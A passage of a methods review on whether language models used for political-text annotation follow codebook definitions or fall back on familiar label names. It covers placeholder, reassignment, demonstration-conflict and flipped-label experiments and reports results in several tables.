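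*When F1 Is Not Enough* (2026), which proposes a way to audit codebooks before annotation starts, distinguishes three reasons a model may disagree with a human label: the model broke a clear rule, the codebook never stated the relevant distinction, or the human label is itself ambiguous or inconsistent. Disagreement in a placeholder test is also hard to interpret, because the human labels may depend on things the coders knew but the codebook omits. Halterman and Keith (2026), in *What is a protest anyway?*, argue that language models can tempt researchers to skip defining their categories. If a team has defined its categories badly, good results under the original names may hide the problem.

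Finally, codes are harder to keep track of than words. A model that correctly identifies a riot in a summary must still match it to the right one of twelve nearly identical codes. An error at this step lowers the score but doesn't measure how well the model interpreted the definition. Repeating the definition-recovery test with the codes would be one way to estimate the size of this problem.

### When the label name alone did better than the name and definition

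Another result that seems to show models ignoring definitions comes from an ablation, an experiment that removes parts of the prompt to find out what each contributes. Halterman and Keith removed parts of the BFRS prompt for Mistral-7B and obtained these weighted F1 scores:

| Prompt | Weighted F1 |
|---|---|
| Full codebook prompt | 0.53 |
| Full prompt without the output reminder | 0.42 |
| Label names and definitions only | 0.20 |
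| Label names only | 0.29 |

Removing the definitions raised the score from 0.20 to 0.29. Halterman and Keith call this surprising and suggest that the model may not fully follow the definitions.

The two shortest prompts also lacked the output reminder, and removing that reminder alone lowered the full prompt's score by 0.11. Without an instruction to write only the label name, the model could respond to a longer prompt by discussing the definitions or giving several labels, although the published scores do not show how often this happened. Mishra and colleagues kept the output instructions in all their prompts, and in their tests the codebook helped the same model. Their label-only score on the test set was 0.449, which is 0.16 higher than Halterman and Keith's, so the instructions around the list evidently have a large effect.

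The effect of the reminder also varied. In Halterman and Keith's 2024 preprint, removing it made no difference to Mistral-7B's score. The improvement from 0.20 to 0.29 thus comes from one model under an unusually bare prompt. It shows that a definition can make a model's answers worse, but it gives no reason to expect that deleting definitions will help when the output instructions are kept.

### The rally that the codebook called a demonstration

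Halterman and Keith also read a sample of Mistral-7B's answers. They judged 38 percent of 24 answers on BFRS correct and attributed 50 percent to mistakes of meaning or reasoning. Their best-known example comes from the other protest dataset, the Crowd Counting Consortium's reports from the United States.

The report describes about three dozen people outside a statehouse "for a rally supporting the impeachment and removal of President Donald Trump." The human label was DEMONSTRATION, which the codebook defines as a crowd gathering to show an external audience its support for political demands, typically with signs or banners visible to passers-by. Mistral-7B labeled the event RALLY. Its explanation mentioned the crowd's signs and a short march, and concluded that the event fitted the definition of a rally.

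Halterman and Keith attribute the answer to lexical overlap, meaning that the model chose a label whose name appeared in the text. The model's explanation isn't conclusive, because a model can give a plausible reason that played no part in its choice. The model probably wasn't just reluctant to use DEMONSTRATION, either. The coders had given that label to only 17 of the 1,009 reports in the development set, and Halterman and Keith report a precision of 0.02 and a recall of 0.18 for it, so Mistral-7B must have applied it to more than a hundred other reports. The word "rally" in the first sentence is a reasonable explanation for this answer, although one case can't establish it.

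Overlap between a label's name and the text can also produce correct answers. The model labelled the sentence "Plaid Cymru supports peaceful negotiations over destructive warfare" as PEACE, and it labelled a South African party's promise to end government corruption as POLITICAL_CORRUPTION. A placeholder removes these word matches along with the name's descriptive meaning and any judgement it conveys. Some of the resulting fall in accuracy could come from the lost matches. A researcher could separate this effect from the loss of meaning by replacing the name with a synonym that does not appear in the documents.

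### Political events with fifteen categories

*When Better Codebooks Are Not Enough* (He, Brandt and colleagues, 2026) reports scores from placeholder and reassignment tests on a harder task. The main dataset has 1,033 texts in which one actor does something to another, and the model must classify the action. The categories come from PLOVER, a scheme based on CAMEO, and have names such as AID, THREATEN and PROTEST.

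PLOVER often gives different labels to events described in similar words. If a man stages a hunger strike against the Algerian security forces, the label is PROTEST. If he only announces the strike, the label is THREATEN, and if he ends it after negotiations, the label is YIELD. All three texts contain the words "hunger strike", so a model has to determine whether the strike is planned, under way or finished.

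He and colleagues tested Gemma 2 (9B), Qwen 2.5 (7B), Mistral-7B and Llama 3.1 (8B), and averaged their results. One prompt listed only the fifteen label names. A "compact" codebook added short definitions and sorted the categories into four broad groups. An "enriched" codebook added examples and rules for difficult cases, such as counting peacekeepers sent to help as AID, not MOBILIZE. Average macro-F1 rose from 0.457 with names alone to 0.574 with the compact codebook and 0.633 with the enriched one. All four models improved at both steps, though Qwen 2.5's second gain was barely distinguishable from zero.

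Label names alone were enough for a rough classification. With the answers grouped into cooperation and conflict, they scored 0.893, compared with 0.914 for the enriched codebook. The codebook helped mostly with finer distinctions.

The researchers then changed the codebook and reran 312 of the texts. Besides the two codebooks, they tested three other prompts. One asked the model to reason step by step with the enriched codebook, one retrieved only the parts of that codebook relevant to the text, and one gave a demonstration of each category without full definitions. The averages were:

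| Prompt | Accuracy, original names | Weighted F1, placeholders | Weighted F1, reassigned names |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compact codebook | 0.612 | 0.566 | 0.105 |
| Enriched codebook | 0.619 | 0.519 | 0.081 |
| Enriched, step-by-step reasoning | 0.642 | 0.625 | 0.152 |
| Enriched, retrieved parts only | 0.633 | 0.522 | 0.191 |
| Demonstrations without definitions | 0.454 | 0.152 | 0.064 |

The placeholder scores suggest that the models used the definitions. Without definitions, the models had at most one example per category to work out what each code stood for, and they scored 0.152. With definitions, they scored between 0.519 and 0.625. Small models seem able to connect a definition with a label when the label has no meaning of its own, and to do much worse when its ordinary meaning conflicts with the definition. The reassignment results therefore don't show that small models are generally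 unable to connect the two.

One reassignment error shows the conflict. The researchers had attached the name AID to the definition of a threat, and the text read "North Korea threatened to shell the Christmas tree." The changed codebook made AID the correct answer, but a model using retrieved parts of the codebook wrote THREATEN. THREATEN is the usual name for such an event, but it also nearly repeats the verb in the text, so this could be a case of lexical overlap like the one with the rally. Mishra and colleagues have since combined reassignment with fine-tuning and retrieval.

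Reversing the order of the categories in the enriched codebook also changed 21.2 percent of the predictions, or about 66 of 312, although every name kept its own definition. Accuracy rose only from 0.619 to 0.625, so nearly as many answers must have gone from right to wrong as from wrong to right, and others may have gone from one wrong label to another. If a researcher replaced the names and a fifth of the predictions changed, they could not assume that the names were responsible, because a change that should be harmless can have an effect of the same size. Measuring the effect of a harmless change first would give a baseline.

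### Why the scores are hard to compare

He and colleagues scored the original condition by accuracy and the changed conditions by weighted F1, and these measures can differ even for the same predictions. For the compact codebook, the score falls by 0.046 from the accuracy column to the placeholder column, but this drop may partly reflect the change of measure rather than the removal of the label names.

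Recall averaged across categories in proportion to their size always equals accuracy. For example, Mistral-7B's average on BFRS was 0.49, while the weighted F1 for the same answers was 0.53. This difference of 0.04, with no change to the label names, is almost as large as the compact codebook's apparent loss, so the real loss there could be close to zero or about twice the apparent one. The enriched codebook's apparent loss of 0.100 is less likely to come entirely from the change of measure, but the exact size of the real loss is also unknown.

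Scores within the placeholder column can be compared with each other. With placeholders, the compact codebook scored 0.566 and the enriched one 0.519, even though the enriched codebook had scored higher with the original names. He and colleagues give no margins of error for these tests. For a single model and 312 texts, a proportion near 0.55 has a standard error of almost 3 percentage points, so the difference might be partly chance.

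It might also come from label names that remained in the prompt. The researchers renamed the label at the head of each entry but left the original names in the instructions and in some definitions. The compact instructions mention PROTEST and COERCE in a rule about which category takes priority. The enriched instructions mention those two as well as AGREE, SANCTION, AID, MOBILIZE and CONSULT. In the placeholder test, a model that obeyed the rule about peacekeepers would answer AID, which was no longer a valid label, and be marked wrong. The enriched prompt contained more rules of this sort, so the renaming may have damaged it more.

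The problem is worse in the reassignment test. The researchers gave the protest definition the name MOBILIZE, so the correct answer for the hunger strike became MOBILIZE. But the instructions still required the label PROTEST for a protest made to request something, and the sample answers kept their original names. A careful human coder might ask which part of this prompt to follow. He and colleagues acknowledge that their results do not isolate the effect of familiar label meanings, and they did not test people on the changed codebooks.

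Results on the second dataset, which has only two categories, cooperation and conflict, suggest that some failures had little to do with meaning. With placeholders, the compact, enriched and step-by-step prompts scored between 0.82 and 0.87, but the demonstration and retrieval prompts scored close to zero. A model choosing at random between two codes would be right about half the time, so a score near zero means that the models either consistently reversed the codes or, more probably, did not answer with the codes at all. Reporting the share of invalid answers alongside the F1 score would show which happened.

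A cleaner version of either test would replace every occurrence of a label name, including those in cross-references, examples and sample answers, and use the same measure to score both conditions. Removing ordinary words with similar meanings from the definitions is harder. One can hardly define AID without mentioning aid or help, and a definition that avoided all such words might be unclear to people as well.

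### Tests outside politics and on stronger models

Two studies of typed decision models, which choose from a list of options that the user supplies, give a better idea of how much a missing name costs. *Labels Override Definitions in Jev-Style Typed Decision Models* (2026) tested one model that receives each option as a label followed by a definition. On a set of classification tasks its accuracy was:

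| What the model received | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Definitions with matching names | 0.849 |
| Definitions with no names | 0.807 |
| Definitions with arbitrary names | 0.797 |
| Definitions with misleading names | 0.136 |

These figures all use the same measure and help separate the loss of a name's information from the difficulty of using a code. Removing the names lowered performance by about 4 points and using arbitrary names lowered it by about 5, so the codes themselves added perhaps 1 point to the loss, which is well within the margin of error. A misleading name lowered performance far more than a missing one. On the study's other set of tasks, removing the names improved accuracy, so even an apparently suitable name does not always help.

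The same study reversed the experiment with a model that normally receives only the definitions. When the researchers added the names to its input, the model scored 0.851 if the names matched the definitions and 0.228 if the names contradicted them. The researchers had not retrained the model, so its dependence on names came entirely from their presence in the input.

*Rules of Thumb for Decision Models* (2026) found a smaller drop in score for Jev, another typed decision model. Meaningless identifiers with one-line definitions scored 1.1 points below readable names, and 2.3 points below on a fresh set of items. In a smaller comparison on twenty easily confused types of question from bank customers, Jev scored 91.0 percent when given examples under neutral identifiers, compared with 91.4 percent for the names. But a bank customer's question about a lost card is a more conventional category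 than BFRS's ATTACK_ON_STATE, and a one-line definition may describe it well enough. The drop could be larger for a concept that needs a page of exclusions.

A search in December 2026 found no test that replaced a political codebook's label names with placeholders on that year's frontier chat models, though one may exist. The published results above come from much smaller models or models of a different type. He and colleagues note that larger models may behave differently from theirs.

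Stronger models have scored higher with ordinary label names. In July 2024, Halterman and Keith gave the BFRS codebook to GPT-4o, then one of the best models available, and it reached an F1 of 0.74, compared with 0.54 for Mistral-7B. But neither this result nor Çelebi and Penczynski's work with GPT-5.4, which did not change the output codes, shows how a frontier model would score with LABEL_1 in place of RIOT. A stronger model should match codes with definitions more easily, which would reduce the loss from using placeholders. However, it may also have learned more about how people ordinarily use the word "riot" and use that to fill gaps in the codebook, which it could not do if a placeholder replaced the word.

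## Moving definitions to other labels: does the model follow the definition or the name?

A model may score low on a reassignment test because it kept using the names in their ordinary sense, or because it chose labels that fit neither the names nor the definitions. The earlier tests by Halterman and Keith and by He and colleagues gave only one score per condition, which does not show how often each happened. Mishra and colleagues ran a reassignment test, which they call a counterfactual audit, on three political datasets and recorded what each answer matched.

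### Four possible outcomes

The audit gives every definition another category's name. A version with only three of the BFRS categories might look like this:

| Definition | Usual name | Name in the audit |
|---|---|---|
| Groups clash, with no state force involved | RIOT | ASSASSINATION |
| A non-state attacker tries to kill a particular person | ASSASSINATION | TERRORISM |
| Non-state groups use planned political violence against noncombatants | TERRORISM | RIOT |

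Suppose a report describes two student unions fighting with sticks, which human coders labelled RIOT. The audit sorts the model's answer into one of four groups:

- **Definition:** ASSASSINATION, the name now attached to the definition that fits.
- **Original:** RIOT, the name that human coders used.
- **Other:** TERRORISM, a valid label that matches neither.
- **Invalid:** anything without a usable label.

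Definition adherence is the share of answers in the Definition group. Answers are grouped by what they match, not why, so a mistake that happens to match the definition can also count as Definition.

Three categories allow only two complete rearrangements, but twelve allow about 176 million, and some are easier to follow than others. Mishra and colleagues therefore used ten rearrangements per dataset, with 1,000 documents each and no demonstrations. Mistral-7B's average results, in percent, were:

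| Dataset | Definition | Original | Other | Invalid | Uniform guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US protests (8 labels) | 10.75 | 55.80 | 32.35 | 1.10 | 12.5 |
| Violence in Pakistan (12 labels) | 12.87 | 20.93 | 65.34 | 0.86 | 8.3 |
| Party manifestos (49 labels) | 3.24 | 30.25 | 57.94 | 8.57 | 2.0 |

Mistral-7B gave the original label more often than the reassigned one on all three datasets. On the US protests, its definition adherence was lower than random guessing would achieve.

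Random picking is a rough baseline, though, because models don't spread their answers evenly. Only five of the eight US protest labels occur in the data, but a rearrangement can move a common definition to one of the three unused names. An answer also can't match both the original label and the reassigned one, so a model that often gives the original label has fewer chances to match the new one by chance.

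A better baseline uses only the valid answers that differed from the original label. If the model had ignored where the definitions went, a random rearrangement would make one in seven of these answers correct on the US protests, one in eleven on the Pakistani reports and one in 48 on the manifestos. The expected scores would then be about 6.2, 7.1 and 1.3 percent. The actual scores are roughly twice as high, so the model probably followed the moved definitions in a few cases.

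They also disrupted many others. With the ordinary codebook, Mistral-7B had a weighted F1 of 0.545 on the Pakistani reports, but in the audit only 21 percent of its answers matched the original labels. The difference between these measures can't explain so large a gap. Perhaps the model avoided RIOT once that label was paired with a definition of terrorism, but did not apply ASSASSINATION to riots as the new definitions required.

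### Larger models

Mishra and colleagues ran a smaller audit on more models, using 200 documents per dataset and a single rearrangement. Each cell gives the Definition percentage followed by the Original percentage:

| Dataset | Mistral-7B | Llama-3-8B | Llama-3.3-70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| US protests | 16.5 / 56.0 | 28.0 / 45.5 | 24.5 / 57.0 |
| Violence in Pakistan | 6.0 / 15.5 | 18.0 / 32.5 | 24.5 / 45.0 |
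| Party manifestos | 3.0 / 28.5 | 7.0 / 31.5 | 0.0 / 49.5 |

Llama-3.3-70B followed the moved definitions more often than Mistral-7B on two datasets, but never in 200 attempts on the manifestos. It also gave the original label at least as often as either smaller model on every dataset. Its greater ability seems to have helped it both to follow the definitions and to recover the usual labels despite them. The numbers are rough, because Mistral-7B's definition adherence on the Pakistani reports had a standard deviation of 6.5 points across rearrangements.

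### Fine-tuning on human labels

Fine-tuning means training an existing model further on examples of a particular task. Mishra and colleagues fine-tuned Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1-8B separately on each dataset's human-labelled texts, between 4,710 and 20,978 of them. They then repeated the full audit with the same documents and rearrangements. The changes, in percentage points, were:

| Model and dataset | Definition (95% interval) | Original |
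|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, US protests | −3.92 (−8.13 to −0.25) | +10.81 |
| Mistral-7B, Pakistan | −0.18 (−3.20 to +2.84) | +29.44 |
| Mistral-7B, manifestos | −0.12 (−0.99 to +0.73) | +7.78 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, US protests | −2.97 (−4.80 to −1.21) | +9.93 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, Pakistan | +1.15 (−3.96 to +5.73) | +18.96 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, manifestos | +1.96 (+0.73 to +3.19) | +4.63 |

Fine-tuning raised agreement with the original labels in all six cases, by 4.63 to 29.44 points. Definition adherence rose reliably in only one case and fell in two. Under the ordinary codebook, fine-tuning improved weighted F1 for every model and dataset, so a team that checked only this score would have seen only improvement. If that team later revised its codebook, the fine-tuned model might keep applying the old one.

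This result is not very surprising, because the human labels used in training always follow the usual mapping. A model can therefore learn to reproduce them from the texts without using the definitions. Two projects have tried to build different training data that might teach a model to use definitions.

Sainz, García-Ferrero and colleagues (2023), in *GoLLIE*, fine-tuned a model to find and label items such as people and organisations in text, with each dataset's annotation guidelines in the prompt. During training they sometimes replaced the label names with placeholders, so that the model could not rely on them. On datasets it had not trained on, the model's average F1 was 55.3, compared with 42.3 for a version trained without guidelines. Training without the placeholders lowered the score only to 54.6, which is not a statistically significant drop. The training data labelled political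 parties as organisations, and the model often still did so when new guidelines supplied a separate category for parties.

Chakrabarti, Willner and colleagues (2025), in *CoPE*, trained a 9-billion-parameter model to write 1 or 0 for whether a post falls under a given policy. They deliberately wrote policies on hate speech, harassment and five other topics that ranged from permissive to very strict, so that the same post broke one policy and complied with another. The model therefore couldn't succeed by learning one general idea of hate speech. On hate speech posts and policy variations kept out of training, it reached an F1 of 0.91, compared with 0.87 for GPT-4o and 0.73 for Llama-3.1-8B. On an outside hate speech dataset, it tied with GPT-4o at 0.84.

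The comparison doesn't include a version of CoPE trained on one consistent policy per topic, so it doesn't show how much the contradictions helped. The test policies were also variants of ones the model had trained on. Still, the policy text determined the right answer in CoPE's training, whereas in Mishra and colleagues' fine-tuning the model could ignore the definitions without doing worse.

### Definitions against demonstrations

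Many annotation systems search a bank of human-labelled texts for those most similar to the document and put them in the prompt as demonstrations. If a team changes its definitions but keeps the old bank, the definitions and demonstrations in the prompt give the labels different meanings. Mishra and colleagues created this conflict by swapping two labels in each dataset: PROTEST with RALLY, ASSASSINATION with TERRORISM, and WELFARE_POSITIVE with ENVIRONMENTALISM_POSITIVE. They swapped the labels in the definitions, the demonstrations or both, and kept the retrieved texts the same.

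The table shows weighted F1 when the definitions use the swapped labels and the scoring treats the swapped labels as correct. In the neutral-name column, meaningless identifiers replace the familiar category names.

| Model and dataset | No demonstrations | Demonstrations with old labels | Old mapping, neutral names | Demonstrations relabelled to match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, US protests | 0.349 | 0.221 | 0.480 | 0.567 |
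| Mistral-7B, Pakistan | 0.245 | 0.370 | 0.400 | 0.739 |
| Mistral-7B, manifestos | 0.325 | 0.415 | 0.416 | 0.529 |
| Llama-3.3-70B, US protests | 0.470 | 0.279 | 0.454 | 0.597 |
| Llama-3.3-70B, Pakistan | 0.562 | 0.392 | 0.418 | 0.793 |
| Llama-3.3-70B, manifestos | 0.420 | 0.433 | 0.538 | 0.563 |

Relabelling the demonstrations to match the moved definitions raised F1 by between 0.114 and 0.401. The gains were smallest for the manifesto sentences, partly because the two swapped labels cover only about 18 percent of them. When Mishra and colleagues moved every definition instead of just two, Mistral-7B scored between 0.021 and 0.025 with the old demonstrations and between 0.485 and 0.704 with relabelled ones.

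The first column also contains some evidence that the larger model can follow a moved definition. Assassination and terrorism make up about half of the Pakistani reports, so a model that never gave the swapped label in those cases could score no higher than about 0.5. Llama-3.3-70B scored 0.562. It may have given some of the swapped labels because it confused assassination with terrorism, but its score fell to 0.392 when demonstrations with the old labels were present, which suggests that it had been using the definitions until the demonstrations contradicted them.

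The neutral names help separate the effect of the label names from that of the demonstrations. On the US protests, removing the words PROTEST and RALLY more than doubled Mistral-7B's score, from 0.221 to 0.480. On the Pakistani reports, removing the familiar names added only 0.030 for Mistral-7B and 0.026 for the larger model, so the demonstrations were the main reason the models kept to the old mapping there. The small change suggests that neither the descriptive meaning of "terrorism" nor the condemnation it carries mattered much in that prompt, although two effects in opposite directions could have cancelled out.

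Definitions can also reduce the effect of misleading demonstrations. Mishra and colleagues gave Llama-3.3-70B demonstrations with swapped labels and counted how many of its earlier answers switched to the other label of the pair. On the manifesto test set, 71 percent switched when the prompt contained only the demonstrations, but 9 percent switched when it also contained the original codebook. On the Pakistani reports, adding the codebook lowered the rate only from 89 to 79 percent. The codebook prompt also lists the valid labels, so the definitions may not account for the entire reduction.

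### A vote among the nearest examples

Demonstrations raise accuracy a great deal. To test whether they do so by helping the model understand the definitions, Mishra and colleagues compared the model with k-nearest-neighbour classification, a much simpler method. It assigns the most common label among the same retrieved examples, without a language model or a codebook.

On the Pakistani test reports, adding demonstrations to the codebook raised Mistral-7B's score from 0.548 to 0.774, while the vote scored 0.760. Across the Pakistani reports and the manifestos, the vote recovered 74 to 93 percent of what Mistral-7B gained from demonstrations. The language model was most useful when the retrieved examples disagreed. In the quarter of manifesto sentences where the two leading labels were closest, Mistral-7B was right 47.6 percent of the time and the vote 28.9 percent. When all the examples had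 the same label, the vote was at least as accurate as either model.

With every definition moved and the demonstrations relabelled to match, Mistral-7B scored 0.485 on the manifestos, 0.497 on the US protests and 0.704 on the Pakistani reports. The vote, which uses no definitions, would have scored higher on each dataset, with 0.515, 0.649 and 0.760. Its scores would be the same as under the old mapping because renaming every category in the bank doesn't change which examples agree with one another. Mistral-7B's scores are therefore no evidence that relabelled demonstrations got the model to apply the definitions. Relabelling the bank is still clearly worthwhile for a team revising its codebook, since the old labels would otherwise pull answers back to the old categories.

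### General and specialist tasks

In *Do LLMs Adhere to Label Definitions?*, Mohammadi, Vedula and colleagues (2025) moved definitions in four tasks outside political science. In e-SNLI, the model decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The other three tasks are more specialised. The model sorts posts about mental health by aspect of well-being in WellXplain, classifies posts as hateful, offensive or normal in HateXplain, and judges whether evidence supports a claim in WiCE. The score is the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 1 for perfect answers and 0 for answers no better than chance.

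Mohammadi and colleagues tried every possible pairing of names and definitions and averaged all the mismatched ones. Each cell gives the score with correct pairings followed by the average with mismatched pairings:

| Model | e-SNLI | WellXplain | HateXplain | WiCE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.83 / 0.74 | 0.35 / 0.17 | 0.42 / 0.27 | 0.32 / 0.16 |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.42 / 0.34 | 0.20 / 0.15 | 0.21 / 0.17 | 0.13 / 0.09 |
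| Phi-3 (3.8B) | 0.24 / 0.23 | 0.32 / 0.11 | 0.20 / 0.06 | 0.05 / 0.04 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.51 / 0.48 | 0.10 / 0.07 | 0.05 / 0.05 | 0.05 / 0.03 |

GPT-4 lost about a tenth of its score on e-SNLI and about half on WellXplain and WiCE. Mohammadi and colleagues conclude that models depend more on definitions in specialist fields, where they have learned less from training.

The paper does not say whether it scored the mismatched runs in the table against the original labels or the reassigned ones. GPT-4's 0.74 on e-SNLI means that the model nearly always ignored the moved definitions if the scoring used the original labels, but nearly always followed them if it used the reassigned ones. The original labels are more likely, because in the paper's opening example Mohammadi and colleagues call it a misclassification when Llama-3 chooses a label other than "neutral" that carries the definition of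 "neutral". Under that scoring, a model that followed every moved definition without error would average about −0.2 on three equally common labels.

The averages also include partial swaps. With three labels, three of the five mismatched pairings leave one name with its proper definition. Mishra and colleagues moved every definition in their audit, so the two sets of results are not directly comparable.

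In another experiment, Mohammadi and colleagues kept the label names but supplied plainly wrong definitions. For instance, they defined "contradiction" as a case where the second sentence must be true if the first is. Llama-3's score on e-SNLI fell from 0.36 with correct definitions to 0.08 with wrong ones, while Phi-3's hardly changed, going from 0.23 to 0.22. GPT-4 declined to answer on e-SNLI, but it did answer on HateXplain, where its score fell from 0.44 to 0.31.

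Adding correct definitions to a prompt that had none lowered all four models' scores on e-SNLI, with GPT-4 falling from 0.86 to 0.80 and Mistral-7B from 0.57 to 0.32. It raised all four models' scores on HateXplain, with GPT-4 rising from 0.33 to 0.36 and Mistral-7B from 0.01 to 0.12. This fits the contrast between general and specialist tasks, but the definitions also differed in how informative they were. The definition of entailment, "if the premise entails the hypothesis", adds nothing to the label's name, whereas the HateXplain definitions explain how hate speech differs from speech that is merely insulting.

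The specialist tasks had exceptions, too. Definitions lowered Llama-3's score on WellXplain from 0.29 to 0.16. Small differences deserve little weight, because Mistral-7B's score on e-SNLI with correct definitions was 0.51, 0.40 or 0.32 in different experiments in the paper.

### A reassigned codebook looks like a mistake

These tests use codebooks that no researcher would write. Mishra and colleagues changed only the label attached to each entry, so an audit prompt can place a definition that begins "A riot is a violent clash" under the name TERRORISM. A human coder would probably suspect that the labels had been mixed up, and might ask about it or reasonably keep labelling riots as RIOT. A model that gives the original label could be making the same correction, in which case its answer would be little evidence of whether it would follow a definition that made sense. GPT-4's refusal to work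 with the wrong e-SNLI definitions suggests that at least some models can detect such conflicts.

This explanation fits the US protest results better than the Pakistani ones. Mistral-7B gave the original label for 56 percent of the US protest reports, not far below its usual performance, as we would expect if it had treated the rearrangement as an error. With the Pakistani codebook, it gave the original label only 21 percent of the time, far less often than if it had made the same correction. Most of its answers there fit neither mapping, which looks more like confusion.

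Researchers can state the unusual mapping openly so that it doesn't look like a mistake. Li, Yan and colleagues (2023) did this in *Instruction-following Evaluation through Verbalizer Manipulation*, using nine two-category tasks with 100 examples of each. For example, they told the model to output "negative" for a film review with positive sentiment. GPT-4's accuracy on film reviews fell by 5 percent compared with the normal labels. On SICK, a task about whether one sentence follows from another, it fell by 99 percent, so the model almost always gave the usual label despite a direct instruction.

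Asking for step-by-step reasoning helped considerably on the inference tasks, but GPT-4's average accuracy over all nine tasks remained 24.3 points below its accuracy with normal labels. The instruction made the intended output clear, so GPT-4 can't have failed because it suspected a misprint. But the film review results show that a model can reverse two familiar labels when the prompt plainly says to and the task is easy.

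Models newer than GPT-4 still have this problem. *Inverse IFEval* (2025), a benchmark of instructions that go against what models learn in training, found that the leading models of its time often fell back on trained habits. Larger models are not reliably better. In *Code over Words* (2026), Llama-3-70B resisted counter-intuitive changes to a game's rules more strongly than the 8B version when the rules were in ordinary English. It resisted them less than the 8B version when the rules were written as variable assignments in code, which removes much of the words' usual meaning.

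An ordinary sentence can undo even an explicit redefinition. Goworek and Dubossarsky (2026), in *Lexical Redefinition Reveals Context-Sensitive Instruction Following*, told Qwen2.5-14B to interpret one word as if it were another, for 870 ordered pairs of words. In their example, the model is told that "letter" means "mouse" and must complete "The cat chased the tiny gray". On average across the pairs, the instruction raised the probability of the substitute word from 0 to 59 percent and lowered that of the natural word from 18 to 2 percent. But when an ordinary sentence such as "The mouse eats crumbs" followed the instruction, the model again preferred "mouse". Without the redefinition, the sentence had almost no effect. Demonstrations with old labels may similarly weaken a revised definition by using the name in its old sense.

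Mishra and colleagues say that their audit tests whether a model adopts a new mapping between names and definitions, not whether it can learn a new category boundary. CAMEO's exclusion of supportive rallies from protest is such a boundary, and it is reasonable enough that a model has no reason to treat it as a misprint. A model could fail the audit and still apply CAMEO's rule, or follow an arbitrary swap of names and still count the president's rally as a protest. Replacing a definition with that of a related concept is closer to the problem researchers face, because the codebook still makes sense afterwards.

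## Flipping the labels in few-shot examples

Few-shot examples can give a label name a new meaning even when the prompt contains no definitions. For example, a prompt might label every favourable film review "negative" and every hostile one "positive". A model that follows these examples would label the next favourable review "negative", while a model that keeps to the ordinary meaning of the words would label it "positive". Researchers use flipped labels to study in-context learning, a model's ability to pick up a task from its prompt without further training.

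### Random labels

The debate began when Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*, replaced the correct labels in the demonstrations with labels drawn at random from the same set, a milder change than flipping them. They tested six language models with 774 million to 175 billion parameters on up to 26 datasets, usually with 16 demonstrations per prompt. Scores fell by only 0 to 5 points, and by 2.6 points on average in classification tasks. Using random English words instead of the task's own labels lowered scores by a further 5 to 16 points in the usual set-up, where the model predicts the label from the text. Min and colleagues concluded that demonstrations help mostly by showing which labels are available, what the texts look like and how to format an answer.

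Random labels are a weak test of whether a model can learn a new mapping, because they don't follow one. With two categories, about half of them are still correct. Min and colleagues also tried demonstrations in which every label was wrong, and the 6-billion-parameter GPT-J lost nearly 10 points on classification. In a later version of the paper, they acknowledged that another team had found a substantial drop in performance with reversed labels.

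Kossen, Gal and Rainforth (2023), in *In-Context Learning Learns Label Relationships but Is Not Conventional Learning*, found that even random labels harm predictions more than accuracy scores indicate. They gave Llama and Falcon models as many demonstrations as the prompt could hold and measured the probability each model assigned to the correct label. If a model could do the task at all, random labels nearly always lowered that probability significantly. The drop was larger with more demonstrations and in larger models. Min and colleagues had mostly used 16 demonstrations, and only one of their models had more than 20 billion parameters.

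### Flipped labels and model size

*Larger language models do in-context learning differently* (Wei, Lu, Chen and colleagues, 2023) tested the effect of consistently flipped labels on three families of OpenAI models (GPT-3, InstructGPT and Codex) and two from Google (PaLM and Flan-PaLM). The models performed two-category tasks such as sentiment and hate speech classification. Each prompt had 16 demonstrations per category under the plain headings "Input" and "Output". The researchers flipped a growing share of the demonstration labels but scored the answers against the true labels, so a model that followed the flipped labels would score below 50 percent.

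The accuracy of text-davinci-002, an InstructGPT model, fell from 90.3 percent with correct labels in its examples to 22.5 percent with all labels flipped. It therefore followed the flipped labels on roughly three quarters of the texts. Smaller models hardly changed their answers. Wei, Lu and colleagues concluded that models gain the ability to override a label's usual meaning as they get larger.

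The evidence for a size threshold is mixed. The accuracy of the largest GPT-3 model, with about 175 billion parameters, fell only to the level of guessing. The researchers classed it as "small" because it behaved like the small models, which makes the rule partly circular. On one task, telling subjective sentences from objective ones, accuracy dropped in every model family and at every size. Kossen and colleagues also dispute the claim that small models ignore flipped labels. Their models, some with only 7 billion parameters, learned flipped labels to some extent, with accuracy above guessing. However, the models remained less certain of their answers than with ordinary labels, and this gap stopped shrinking as the number of demonstrations grew. An instruction announcing the flip helped when the prompt contained few demonstrations but made no difference with many.

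Instruction tuning, which is further training on tasks phrased as instructions, also made PaLM models less likely to follow flipped labels. With all labels flipped, the accuracy of PaLM models fell as low as 31 percent, but none of the instruction-tuned versions, called Flan-PaLM, fell below the level of guessing. Researchers who annotate texts nearly always use instruction-tuned models.

### Neutral words in place of familiar names

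A model might fail a flipped-label test because it keeps following the usual meanings of the label names, or because it can't learn any mapping from demonstrations. Wei, Lu and colleagues repeated their tests with the placeholder labels "Foo" and "Bar", which helps separate these explanations. Large models lost little accuracy compared with the ordinary names, and small ones lost much more. On hate speech and on textual entailment (whether one sentence follows from another), two smaller Codex models stayed close to guessing, while the largest, code-davinci-002, exceeded 80 percent accuracy. That model did about as well with numbers, letters or the names of fruit as with ordinary labels.

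The researchers then compared "Foo" and "Bar" with flipped labels, this time counting an answer as correct if it followed the mapping in the demonstrations. Models almost always did better with the placeholders. The largest gap was 74 points, for text-curie-001 on SST-2, a set of sentences from film reviews. This medium-sized model could learn which reviews were "Foo" but not that favourable reviews were now "negative". Kossen and colleagues likewise found that their own models learned arbitrary labels such as "A" and "B" more slowly than ordinary labels but faster than flipped ones. It made no difference which letter stood for which category.

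These comparisons are good evidence that models have difficulty following a new mapping when the label names are familiar. They don't show which part of a name's meaning is responsible. The label "hate" both describes a text and condemns it, and swapping it with "not hate" moves both parts of that meaning at once. Using a placeholder instead removes both.

Sun, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Text Classification via Large Language Models*, compared six kinds of label names on SST-2. They used text-davinci-003, with demonstrations that included a list of clues, written reasoning and a label.

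| Kind of label name | Favourable / unfavourable | Accuracy, percent |
|---|---|---|
| Annotation words | Positive / Negative | 96.86 |
| Special tags | Tags made from "pos" and "neg" | 96.65 |
| Synonyms | Great / Terrible | 96.27 |
| Numbers | One / Two | 95.66 |
| Random words | Cf / Ng | 95.06 |
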